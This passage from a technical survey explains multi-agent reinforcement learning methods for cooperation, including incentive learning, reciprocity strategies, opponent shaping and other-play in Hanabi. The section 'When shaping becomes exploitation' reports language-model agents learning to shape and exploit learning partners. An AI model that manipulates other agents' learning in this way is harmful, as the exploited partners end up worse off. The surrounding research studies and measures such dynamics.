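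Their method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), gives each agent a second network, an incentive function that decides how much to reward each of the others for what they do. Training repeats three steps:

1. The agents play an episode, and each updates its policy using its extrinsic reward plus the incentives it received.
2. They play another episode with the updated policies.
3. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to increase its own extrinsic return in the second episode, minus a cost for the incentives it gave in the first.

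The adjustment uses the chain rule. If $\eta^i$ stands for the weights of agent $i$'s incentive function, $\hat\theta^j$ for the updated policy weights of agent $j$, and $J^i$ for $i$'s return in the second episode, then

$$\nabla_{\eta^i} J^i = \sum_{j\neq i}\big(\nabla_{\eta^i}\hat\theta^j\big)^{\!\top}\,\nabla_{\hat\theta^j} J^i.$$

The first factor describes how the incentives changed what $j$ learned, and the second describes how that change affected $i$'s return. LIO is therefore a form of opponent shaping, in which an agent accounts for its effect on what a co-player learns.

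In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, a player who receives a reward of more than 1 for cooperating does better by cooperating whatever the partner does. The partner gains 3 from this, so an LIO agent has to learn that giving a reward of 1.5 is worthwhile even if the full amount is deducted from its own payoff. Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents reach mutual cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma without memory of earlier rounds. In Escape Room, their agents consistently found the best possible outcome, while ordinary learners never earned a positive reward. In Cleanup, LIO agents reached a nearly optimal division of labour.

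Unlike gifts, LIO's incentives aren't deducted from the reward that trains the giver's policy. The penalty for giving them affects only how the agent adjusts its incentive function. In the basic version, an agent also needs access to the others' policy weights and learning updates. A decentralized version estimates these from the others' observations, actions and rewards. Yang and colleagues argue that this information is available wherever incentives are practical. That seems too strong, because an agent can reward another for cleaning a river after watching it clean, without knowing everything the cleaner sees or earns.

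An incentive that works can also stop working if the game's rewards change in scale. If all payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma are multiplied by ten, the dilemma is the same, but making cooperation the better choice now takes a payment of more than 10, and one of 1.5 has almost no effect. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* reports this kind of failure for LIO. LIO agents cooperated in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the original payoffs but much less after rescaling. Inequity aversion did not produce cooperation in either version.

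The paper's own method, DRIVE, bases the size of the incentive on the agents' rewards. If an agent does at least as well on a step as it expected, it sends the value of its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts this value from its own average reward so far and sends back the difference. The sender adds the lowest reply to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts from its own reward the lowest difference it calculated.

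If a defector earns 4 from a cooperator who earns 0 and has averaged 0 so far, the cooperator replies with −4. Assuming that only the defector sends its reward, the exchange swaps their payoffs, leaving the defector with 0 and the cooperator with 4. If both cooperate and have been earning 3, the differences are 0 and nothing changes. Against a cooperator, an agent then gets 3 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, and against a defector it gets 4 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation remains better if all the payoffs are multiplied by ten.

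The paper proves that this exchange favours mutual cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemmas of any scale, but it doesn't prove that learning agents will reach it. The exchange also relies on agents following the protocol. In the example, the defector could have kept its reward of 4 by not reporting it. A designer who can require selfish agents to report their rewards and accept deductions already has considerable control over them, though DRIVE needs only local exchanges, not a central total.

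### Estimating another agent's reward from one's own

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (October 2026) keeps preferences like inequity aversion and prosocial reward but bases them on estimates of other agents' rewards, which each agent makes using its model of its own rewards. For example, an agent that has learned that eating an apple gives a reward of 1 can estimate that another agent also receives 1 when it sees that agent eat an apple.

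The agent can use these estimates in two ways. It can add the social term to its reward, as in ordinary inequity aversion, or it can leave its reward unchanged and adjust the weight the learning algorithm puts on each action, so that actions followed by good results for others become more likely. Adding the term to the reward worked better for inequity aversion, while adjusting the weights was generally safer for a prosocial preference.

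The researchers also let an agent add an estimate of another agent's future rewards, which it makes by applying its own critic to the other agent's situation. Without this estimate, an agent that has just cleaned the river would appear far behind, because the traces cover only past rewards.

In a fully visible version of Cleanup with five agents, the most productive group used a prosocial preference based on true rewards and collected 1,530 apples. Its poorest agent earned nothing, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Self-referenced inequity aversion with the look-ahead collected about 12% fewer apples, but each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. Its poorest agent earned more than twice as much as the poorest agent under inequity aversion with true rewards.

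Surprisingly, agents did better with estimates than with the actual rewards. According to the paper, true rewards make an agent that has just eaten appear too far ahead of one that is cleaning. With true rewards and a strong penalty for being ahead, agents stopped eating altogether, so the researchers had to choose a weak penalty for that version. The self-referenced agents also had the look-ahead, while the inequity-averse agents with true rewards did not, so the result is better evidence for looking ahead than for estimating rewards.

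The other two games gave less one-sided results. In a five-player Escape Room, where three agents must pull the lever for the other two to leave, the best self-referenced agents reached the maximum group return of 17, as did agents that saw the true rewards, but the same agents took the penalty for pulling the lever in every episode. Keeping a record of who had gained in earlier episodes spread the penalty more evenly but lowered the group's return.

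In Harvest with seven agents, agents with a self-referenced prosocial preference earned twice the return of selfish learners and ate apples four times later on average. Agents with access to true rewards collected even more apples, although most of the extra apples went to a single agent. Estimating rewards was hardest in this game because the fining beam's penalty of 50 dominated what the reward model learned.

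Self-referenced inequity aversion collapsed when each agent could see only a window of 15 by 15 squares, even though the reward estimates were as accurate as before. The look-ahead caused problems because an agent judging another's future from a window onto a different part of the map saw differences that weren't real and tried to avoid them. Removing the look-ahead partly restored cooperation, and adding it to agents with true rewards ruined their cooperation too. The prosocial version that changed the weight on actions kept working, so it is more promising for realistic settings.

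The researchers also tested agents that value the same thing differently. In Cleanup, two of five agents received a reward of 2 for an apple and the others received 1, so no agent could estimate every other agent's reward correctly. The self-referenced groups still produced about as much as those with true rewards and left their poorest agent better off. But agents that valued apples more didn't get more of them, even in groups where agents knew the true rewards. The researchers varied only how much an apple was worth. If one agent received reward for apples and another for something the first had never experienced, the first couldn't use its model of its own reward to estimate how the second was doing.

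## Can agents learn to cooperate without a change in their rewards?

The methods so far give agents a reason to cooperate by changing their rewards. Agents that meet repeatedly may already have such a reason, because defecting now can lose them a partner's cooperation later. Selfish learners usually fail to act on it. Some researchers therefore build agents that return cooperation and punish defection, while others change the learning method so that an agent accounts for its effect on what its partner learns.

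### Reciprocity in a repeated game

In the first section's Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose two players repeat this game indefinitely and one uses tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move. A partner that always cooperates earns 3 a round. One that always defects earns 4 once and 1 in every later round. With a discount factor $\gamma$, cooperating pays more if

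$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} > 4 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

which holds whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 1/3. At $\gamma = 0.96$, always cooperating is worth 75 and always defecting is worth 28.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, give four reasons for tit-for-tat's popularity. The strategy avoids exploitation by defectors, cooperates with other conditional cooperators, lets players return to cooperation after an accidental defection, and is simple enough for a partner to see that cooperating is the best reply. Recovery from accidents works best with a forgiving partner, since two tit-for-tat players can respond to a single accidental defection by taking turns defecting.

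Mutual defection also remains stable in the repeated game, because nobody gains by cooperating with a partner that always defects. Agents need some memory to reciprocate, because the current image in a game often doesn't show what a partner did earlier. But Lerer and Peysakhovich show that even when players remember the previous round, learning can lead to constant defection more readily than to strategies that maintain cooperation.

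### Tit-for-tat in games played over many steps

In a game learned from images, no single action counts as defection, so an agent can't simply copy its partner's last move. Lerer and Peysakhovich's solution, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), works as follows:

1. Two agents train on the sum of their rewards, which produces a cooperative policy.
2. Two agents train on their own rewards, which produces a defecting policy.
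3. In play, the amTFT agent starts with the cooperative policy. When its partner departs from that policy, the agent estimates how much the partner gained. It simulates continuations from the partner's actual action and from the cooperative one, with both players cooperating afterwards, and compares the partner's average rewards.
4. The agent keeps a running total of these gains. When the total passes a threshold, it switches to the defecting policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained. It then returns to cooperation.

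In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a partner who exploits a cooperator gains 1 compared with mutual cooperation, and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection. One round of punishment is therefore enough. Unlike tit-for-tat, amTFT returns to cooperation after the punishment whatever the partner did in the meantime.

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the method in Coins and in a version of the Atari game Pong where the player who scores gets a reward of 1 and the partner gets −2. The two players do best together in this version by hitting the ball back and forth without scoring. In the table, "safety" is a strategy's reward against a defector minus a defector's reward against a defector, and "incentive" is how much more the strategy's partner earns by always cooperating than by always defecting.

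| Strategy | Coins: reward with a copy | Coins: safety | Coins: incentive | Pong: reward with a copy | Pong: safety | Pong: incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 | −1 | −18 | −14 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 | −7 | 0 | −19 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 | −2 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 | −7 | 0 | −18 |

Only approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) made cooperation the better choice for its partner. Grim trigger, which defects forever once its partner takes an action that its own cooperative policy would not, did no better than constant defection. Two networks can cooperate equally well with slightly different moves, so grim trigger punishes harmless differences as if they were defection. An agent therefore has to judge its partner's actions by their consequences.

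The researchers also trained new selfish learners in Coins against fixed strategies. The learners exploited a partner that always cooperated, but learned to cooperate with amTFT, and both players then earned more. This shows that a selfish learner can learn to cooperate without a change in its own reward. But the amTFT agent gets its cooperative policy from a common reward, and it needs a simulator to judge its partner. The method also assumes that any two cooperative policies work together. That would be a problem in Cleanup, where two cooperative agents may still have to settle who cleans the river.

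Morri and colleagues remove the need for the partner's reward in their method, reciprocal Q-augmentation. Let $Q(s,a,b)$ be the return an agent expects in situation $s$ if it takes action $a$ and its partner takes action $b$. The agent learns to predict $\hat b$, the partner's response to $a$. It then trains a cooperative policy on the following sum, where the designer chooses the weight $w$:

$$Q(s,a,b) + w\,Q(s,\hat b,a).$$

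The second term is the agent's own expected return if the two players swapped actions, and it stands in for the partner's return. Subtracting this term instead of adding it produces a defecting policy. As in amTFT, the agent switches to this policy for a while after its partner defects, but it measures the defection by its own loss.

Against a selfish PPO learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that always used the cooperative policy earned 0.7 a round while its partner earned 3.7. When the agent switched between its two policies, the pair earned a total of 5.99 out of a possible 6, whereas two PPO learners earned a total of 2. The agent could learn both policies during the interaction, without training beforehand.

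The method adds a term to the quantity the policy maximizes but leaves the reward unchanged. Because this term works like a prosocial preference based on the agent's own rewards, the partner's cooperation is better evidence of reciprocity than the agent's cooperation.

The advantage of switching largely disappeared in CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of Cleanup on a 4-by-5 grid. Two PPO learners earned a total of 14 ± 5, a PPO learner with the switching agent earned 16 ± 2, and one with the always-cooperative agent earned 18 ± 5. The switching agent tried to knock out its partner about twice as often as the cooperative agent did. The switching agent's partner cleaned somewhat more, but the harder problem was dividing the work. The method is also limited to two players, so the agent always has only one partner to punish. In a larger group, an agent that stops cleaning the river to punish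 a defector also hurts the cooperators.

### Accounting for a partner's next update

In both methods, the researchers build the switch between cooperation and punishment into the agent. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) instead tried to get reciprocity to emerge from the learning rule. Their method, LOLA, is the original form of opponent shaping.

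Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the weights of the two agents' policies, and let $V^1$ and $V^2$ be their expected returns. An independent learner, which this literature calls a naive learner, follows the gradient $\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$ as if $\theta^2$ were fixed. A LOLA agent instead maximizes its return after the co-player's next update:

$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2), \qquad \Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

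Here $\eta$ is the co-player's learning rate. If the update is small, a first-order expansion gives

$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2) \approx V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2) + (\Delta\theta^2)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

The co-player's update depends on $\theta^1$, because what it learns depends on how agent 1 treats it. Foerster and colleagues differentiate through this dependence but hold the last factor, $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$, constant. Agent 1 then follows

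$$\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1 + \eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\big)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2.$$

The first term is the naive learner's gradient. The second combines how much agent 1 would gain from a change in the co-player's policy with how agent 1's policy affects the direction of that change.

A simplified Prisoner's Dilemma shows the effect. With the payoffs above, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability $p$ after the co-player has cooperated and $q$ after it has defected, while the co-player cooperates with probability $y$ in every round. Agent 1 then cooperates in a fraction $m = q + (p-q)y$ of rounds, and the average payoffs, ignoring discounting, are

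$$V^1 = 1 - m + 3y, \qquad V^2 = 1 - y + 3m.$$

If $p$, $q$ and $y$ are all 0.5, the naive gradient is −0.5 for both $p$ and $q$, so a naive learner cooperates less whatever its partner did. LOLA's extra term is $+9\eta$ for $p$ and $-9\eta$ for $q$. If $\eta$ exceeds 1/18, agent 1 learns to cooperate more after cooperation and less after defection, which moves it toward tit-for-tat. The co-player's gradient is $3(p-q)-1$, so once $p$ exceeds $q$ by more than 1/3, the co-player also learns to cooperate.

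LOLA's extra term depends on a prediction of the co-player's next update, so agent 1 needs the co-player's learning rule. It assumes that the co-player is a naive learner, and it has to know or estimate the co-player's weights, rewards and learning rate.

Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents 50 times in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that gave each agent −1 a round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and naive learners −1.98. The probability of playing tit-for-tat was 81.0% for LOLA agents and 20.8% for naive learners. Naive learners received almost exactly the reward for mutual defection, so the 20.8% can't mean that a fifth of their pairs cooperated. LOLA agents averaged −1.17 when they had to estimate gradients from sampled games.

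In the Coins game, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, while naive learners picked up coins of either colour. This share fell to about 60% when LOLA agents had to infer each other's policies from their actions.

LOLA's assumption about the co-player is also wrong when two LOLA agents play each other. *COLA* (2022) describes their behaviour as "arrogant" because each expects to shape the other without adapting in return. It also notes that LOLA can move agents away from stable outcomes that ordinary learning would preserve.

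### Shaping by trial and error

Model-free opponent shaping doesn't require knowing how the co-player updates its policy. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes training as a series of trials, each containing several episodes with the same co-player. The co-player updates its policy after every episode, but the shaper updates only at the end of the trial, to increase its total reward over all the episodes. If being generous in the first episode makes the co-player more cooperative in the fourth, the later reward reinforces the earlier generosity.

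The shaper needs memory that lasts across episodes so it can respond to changes in the co-player. The early method M-FOS uses two levels, with an outer agent choosing the policy of an inner agent that plays the game. Its successor, SHAPER, uses a single recurrent network that carries memory from one episode to the next. Both methods still require a clear division in training between co-players that update often and a shaper that updates rarely.

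Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* that M-FOS also observes both players' policies in matrix games. Their method, DUOS, uses reinforcement learning to find an update rule. After each 20-round match, a network receives the agent's own payoffs and its record of the match, including the co-player's observed moves. The network then calculates how much to change the agent's probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. The researchers trained this network to maximize the agent's return over 100 matches, during which the co-player was often learning too.

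In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DUOS led a naive learner to cooperate in 92.9% of rounds by the end of 50 matches, while DUOS cooperated in only 16.4%. In a rerun where DUOS used its final policy from the start, the naive learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. The effect therefore came from how DUOS changed its behaviour over time, which is good evidence that it shaped the other agent's learning.

Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 93.4% of rounds. This is weaker evidence that selfish agents can learn to cooperate, because for 40% of its training DUOS played a copy of itself and both received a common reward, the average of their returns. Once trained, DUOS doesn't need its partner's rewards.

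DUOS also lost its shaping ability in Coins. Lee and colleagues had to use a simpler rule there, which could only rescale an ordinary learning update, and training left that update almost unchanged. DUOS therefore learned like a naive learner, though it came third of five methods in the Coins tournament.

### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

DUOS's treatment of naive learners resembles extortion, in which an agent gives its partner just enough to make cooperation worthwhile and keeps most of the benefit. In the simplified game above, suppose agent 1 cooperates 40% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after the partner defects. The partner earns 1 a round by always defecting and 1.2 by always cooperating, so a naive learner gradually learns to cooperate, and agent 1 then earns 3.6 a round.

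Suppose both players use this strategy. Cooperating one more time lowers a player's payoff by 1 in that round, but it makes the other player 40 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the next, which adds 1.2 to the first player's expected payoff. Both players therefore have an incentive to cooperate more often, and this incentive grows as they do so. As a result, two agents that each try to extort the other can end up cooperating.

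*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) uses mutual extortion to explain LOLA's results. LOLA agents that look only a few updates ahead expect their co-players to still resemble extortionists, and these agents learn to cooperate. Agents that look many updates ahead expect their co-players to become much easier to exploit, so they try to extort each other and cooperation fails. The paper also reports that shapers, agents that influence how their co-players learn, cooperated when trained in a group that included naive learners.

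Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that a group of agents can learn to cooperate without separate naive learners and shapers. They trained agents whose recurrent networks take in the whole history of a game. Such networks can learn in context, meaning that they adapt to what has happened in a game without changing their weights. The same agent can therefore learn quickly within each game and slowly between games, when training updates its weights.

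Each game was 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a reward of 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for exploiting a cooperator and −1 for being exploited. An agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies, each defined by five random probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents had to work out from the game itself what kind of opponent they were facing.

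The researchers tried two learning algorithms, an ordinary actor-critic method and predictive policy improvement. The second trains a network to predict the actions, observations and rewards in a game, starting with 200,000 games between random fixed strategies. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and shifts its choice toward actions with higher predicted returns.

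With both algorithms, learning agents came to cooperate with each other across 10 random seeds. Weis and colleagues then changed the training in two ways, and each change led to mutual defection:

- They removed the fixed strategies, so agents trained only against another learner. For the predictive agents, they also replaced the initial training games with games of random actions.
- They kept the fixed strategies but identified each opponent at the start. An agent received the probabilities that defined a fixed strategy, or a signal that the opponent was another learner.

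The agents in the second result met the same variety of opponents as the ones that cooperated, so variety alone was not enough to produce cooperation. Agents also needed a reason to learn about an opponent during the game and adapt to it.

The researchers tested their explanation in steps. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to identify its opponent and find the best response within a single game. They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the first by exploiting its tendency to adapt. With the predictive method, the new agent earned about 0.9 per round, slightly less than it would have earned from mutual cooperation, because the first agent took time to adapt and didn't always cooperate. With the actor-critic method, the new agent earned about 1.25.

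Finally, they trained two extortionists against each other. Each made the other more cooperative during the game, and weight updates reinforced this change between games. The predictive agents learned to cooperate. The actor-critic agents also became more cooperative at first, but with some random seeds they later returned to mutual defection. In the full experiment, agents also played against fixed strategies throughout training, so they had to keep adapting to their opponents.

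The experiments support this chain of events well in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Weis and colleagues suggest that it could also apply to foundation models, large models trained on varied data, because these models already learn in context. Their experiments used small networks in a game with two players and two actions. Random strategies are easy to generate in such a game, and many respond to an opponent's actions. In Cleanup, most random policies would wander without cleaning or reciprocating, so designers would have to find useful training partners another way. The agents would also have to learn how to cooperate before they could learn to do so conditionally. Other researchers have tried varied partners in spatial games, mostly to prepare agents to play with strangers.

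### When shaping becomes exploitation

Shaping lets an agent benefit from its partner's learning, but the partner may end up worse off. Garcia Segura and colleagues demonstrated this with copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model from Google. Each model received a description of the game and the last round's result, then chose an action by producing a single token. The shaper also received a count of all earlier outcomes in the trial. Each trial had five episodes of 20 rounds, and the partner updated after each episode.

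| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper defected almost all the time while its partner kept cooperating. Extortion would have been better for the partner, leaving it with more than the reward of 1 per round that it could get by always defecting. The result shows that the shaper was effective, but also that the partner learned poorly. The shaper's additional information doesn't explain the result, because an ordinary learner with a similar summary did not have the same effect.

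The same method helped both players in the Stag Hunt, where 90% of pairs of ordinary learners had settled on the safe but less rewarding option. A selfish shaper has no reason to exploit its partner there, because it earns most when both hunt the stag. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the partner was easy to exploit, and to get cooperation the researchers had to raise the shaper's own reward for mutual cooperation until it was the highest payoff. Giving the shaper the sum of both players' payoffs didn't work, because it then cooperated while its partner defected.

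An agent that exploits its partner can still leave the partner better off. When Foerster and colleagues paired a LOLA agent with a naive learner, the LOLA agent earned −1.28 a round and the naive learner −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners paired together, which earned −1.99 each. Two LOLA agents earned −1.04 each, so the naive learner would have done better still by switching to LOLA.

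But two shapers don't always cooperate. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, M-FOS and SHAPER usually did not give way in Chicken, and they had the two lowest scores in that game when each played a copy of itself. Lee and colleagues suggest that these methods learned mainly to exploit because they trained only against naive learners. Weis and colleagues' agents, by contrast, also trained against learners that could extort them in return.

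A learner can limit its losses by cooperating conditionally, as amTFT does. Lee and colleagues instead trained DUOS against opponents designed to exploit it. In Matching Pennies, a zero-sum game, this reduced an opponent's maximum gain from 0.376 to 0.144. Garcia Segura and colleagues warn that language models that keep learning from their interactions could be exploited by agents with no access to their weights. Their experiments support this for a small model choosing between two actions, but larger models that can negotiate in words might be harder to exploit or better at exploiting others.

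## What does other-play fix that self-play gets wrong?

Other-play is a training method for games in which all agents receive the same reward, so no agent gains by exploiting its partner. Agents can still fail, because a game may allow several equally good but incompatible ways of working together. Hu, Lerer and colleagues designed the method in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). In the problem they call zero-shot coordination, agents meet a partner they have never trained with and play a single episode, with no time to change their policies.

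### Why training with a copy works in chess

In self-play, an agent trains only with copies of itself or with the fixed group it belongs to. Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and two-player poker, which are zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

Suppose two separate training runs each find optimal policies for a two-player zero-sum game, and a player from one run then meets an opponent from the other. The player's policy guarantees it at least some value $v$ against any opponent, and the opponent's policy holds any player to at most $v$, so the result is $v$, just as it was in training. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that this interchangeability is why the two sides in a self-play run can adapt very closely to each other without harm.

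Games with a shared reward lack this property. Two robots that meet head-on avoid a collision if both swerve left or both swerve right. Each training run settles on one side at random, so robots from the same run never crash, but robots from different runs crash half the time. The choice of side is a convention, an arbitrary agreement that works only with partners who share it.

Researchers measure this weakness with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Let $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$ be the expected return when one policy controls player 1 and another controls player 2. If one run produces the pair $\pi$ and another the pair $\rho$, their cross-play score is

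$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[J(\pi^1,\rho^2) + J(\rho^1,\pi^2)\big],$$

so each run supplies each player once. A pair's self-play score is simply $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$. If self-play scores are high and cross-play scores are low, the agents depend on conventions that strangers don't know.

### Ten levers

Hu and colleagues use a game to illustrate the problem. Two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, both receive its reward; otherwise, they receive nothing. Nine levers have a reward of 1, and the tenth has a reward of 0.9.

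Self-play agents learn to pull one of the nine levers that pay 1, since that is the best a pair can do. But two agents from separate runs have only a 1 in 9 chance of having learned the same lever, so on average they earn about 0.11. Other-play agents learn to pull the tenth lever, which pays 0.9, because it is the only one with a different payoff and agents from separate runs can both pick it out. Across 30 random seeds, self-play agents earned 1 in training but failed when paired with agents from other runs, while other-play agents earned 0.9 in both settings.

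The odd lever doesn't have to pay nearly as much as the others. If it pays $x$ and each stranger pulls it with probability $p$, otherwise choosing at random among the nine, their expected reward is

$$p^2x + \frac{(1-p)^2}{9}.$$

This is highest either at $p=1$, where it equals $x$, or at $p=0$, where it equals 1/9, so the odd lever is the better choice whenever $x$ is greater than 1/9.

Training with many different partners doesn't teach an agent to pull the tenth lever either. Treutlein and colleagues note that the best response to a population of self-play agents is to pull one of the other nine levers at random, because no agent in the population ever pulls the tenth. An agent learns to pull the tenth only if its partner is also learning to be predictable to a stranger.

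The argument assumes that the levers have no names, colours or positions that both players know. People often coordinate through such cues, as when two friends who have lost each other in New York both go to the same landmark. Language models try this too. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) includes a game whose payoff matrix has many equally good cells, most of them on the diagonal from action 2 to action 10. DeepSeek V3.2 chose action 6 because it is the midpoint of that range. This works only if the partner has the same numbering and the same habit, so choosing the midpoint wouldn't help if the action numbers were shuffled separately for each player. Other-play is meant for cases where agents can't rely on shared labels.

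### Symmetries and the two objectives

A symmetry is a way of relabelling a game that leaves the game itself unchanged. Formally, it is a one-to-one mapping $\phi$ of the states, actions and observations onto themselves such that, for all states, actions and observations,

$$P(\phi(s')\mid\phi(s),\phi(a)) = P(s'\mid s,a),$$
$$R(\phi(s'),\phi(a),\phi(s)) = R(s',a,s),$$
$$O(\phi(o)\mid\phi(s),\phi(a),i) = O(o\mid s,a,i).$$

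Here $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state $s'$, $R$ gives the shared reward, and $O$ gives the probabilities of agent $i$'s observations. Hu and colleagues use the example of a robot in a room with a goal at its centre. Turning the map upside down leaves the problem essentially unchanged, as long as the robot's "up" and "down" actions are also swapped.

$\Phi$ is the set of all symmetries of a game, including the one that changes nothing. In the lever game, it contains every reordering of the nine levers with equal rewards, but no symmetry moves the tenth lever, because its reward is different.

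A symmetry also turns one policy into another. The relabelled policy $\phi(\pi)$ treats relabelled situations as $\pi$ treats the original ones, so if $\pi$ always pulls lever 3 and $\phi$ exchanges levers 3 and 7, then $\phi(\pi)$ always pulls lever 7. Self-play rewards a pair for playing well together as they are. Other-play rewards them for playing well when one of them has a random relabelling:

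| Method | What training maximizes | Value of always pulling lever 3 (pays 1) | Value of always pulling the odd lever (pays 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$ | 1 | 0.9 |
| Other-play | $\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\big]$ | 1/9 | 0.9 |

Relabelling one agent is enough because it has the same effect as relabelling both. Giving both agents the same extra relabelling $\phi_1$ can't change their return, so

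$$J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)) = J\big(\phi_1(\pi^1),\,\phi_1(\phi(\pi^2))\big).$$

If $\phi$ is uniformly random, the combination of $\phi_1$ and $\phi$ is also uniformly random, whatever $\phi_1$ is. Averaging over both gives the return of two agents that each play an independently relabelled version of their policy. Hu and colleagues argue that strangers face this situation. Designers without shared labels can't make their learning rules prefer one version of a policy to another, so each version is equally likely to appear. Other-play finds the policy that does best under these conditions. Hu and colleagues conclude that it is the best learning rule for separate designers to agree on, and that neither designer would gain by abandoning it alone.

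### Relabelling in practice

Implementing this requires very little change to an existing self-play program. In each training episode:

1. The program draws a random symmetry $\phi_i$ for each agent $i$, independently of the other agent's.
2. At every step, it relabels what agent $i$ observes according to $\phi_i$.
3. The agent chooses an action in its own labels, and the program translates the action back before the game continues.
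4. The agents receive their shared reward, and the usual learning algorithm updates the network.

The agents have to receive different relabellings. If both had the same one, they could still match by following a convention such as "pull the lever that looks like number 3".

### Hanabi

Hu and colleagues tested other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. The players try to build five stacks, one for each colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5. A perfect game scores 25. A player can use a turn to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or one rank, but these hints are limited. The players lose a life each time they play a card out of order, and the game ends if they lose all three.

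Skilled partners use hints to convey more than their literal content, and self-play agents invent such meanings freely. The colours are interchangeable, so a hint of "blue" might come to mean "play your newest card" in one training run and "discard it" in another. The researchers used all 120 reorderings of the colours as symmetries. The ranks are not interchangeable, because cards must be played in rank order.

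"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination builds on SAD, then the best available learning method for self-play in Hanabi. It also tests SAD with an auxiliary task designed for the game, in which the network learns to predict whether a card is playable, safe to discard or unknown. For each method, the researchers trained 12 models, using three random seeds for each of four network designs. They then paired the models with one another, and each pair played 10,000 games.

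| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD + other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD + auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD + both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Self-play scores are almost identical in the four rows, so they don't show that SAD agents from separate training runs can hardly play with each other. Other-play raised cross-play scores by nearly 13 points without making agents noticeably worse with their own partners. In the lever game, robustness meant accepting a lower reward, but Hanabi evidently has policies that score about 24 without any agreement about particular colours.

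The auxiliary task alone helped more than other-play alone. It gives agents a reason to base their actions on what they know about the cards, which leaves less room for invented meanings, though it also has to be designed for the game. Once agents had the auxiliary task, other-play added about 4.4 points. Other-play helped in both comparisons, but other methods can also remove much of the miscoordination.

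Network design also affected how well other-play worked. Separately trained agents with the simplest network cooperated almost perfectly, but cross-play scores fell as the networks became more complex and the agents found different strategies. Reordering the colours also doesn't discourage conventions that don't depend on which colour is which. For example, Hu and colleagues' charts of how agents respond to each other's moves show one agent that used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

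The researchers had first tried training a population of agents together, and training agents in levels, with each level learning to play with agents from the levels below. Neither approach produced good cross-play. The researchers later concluded that both would also fail in the lever game, since neither favours the lever that strangers can identify.

### Playing with people

Hu and colleagues tested whether the benefit extends to human partners by recruiting 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an other-play bot and one with a self-play bot, in random order and without any information about either. Both bots played the same decks, with different people, because some decks are much harder than others.

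People scored 15.75 on average with the other-play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the other-play bot and 85% with the self-play bot. On matching decks, people scored higher with the other-play bot 15 times, lower 3 times and the same twice, which would be unlikely if the bots were equally good partners ($p = 0.004$).

This is good evidence that people did better with one bot than with the other, but it doesn't isolate the effect of other-play. The researchers trained the other-play bot themselves, with the auxiliary task and a modified training set-up, and chose the model with the best cross-play performance. They downloaded the self-play bot from an earlier project. A cleaner test would have compared two bots trained in the same way, except that only one used relabelling.

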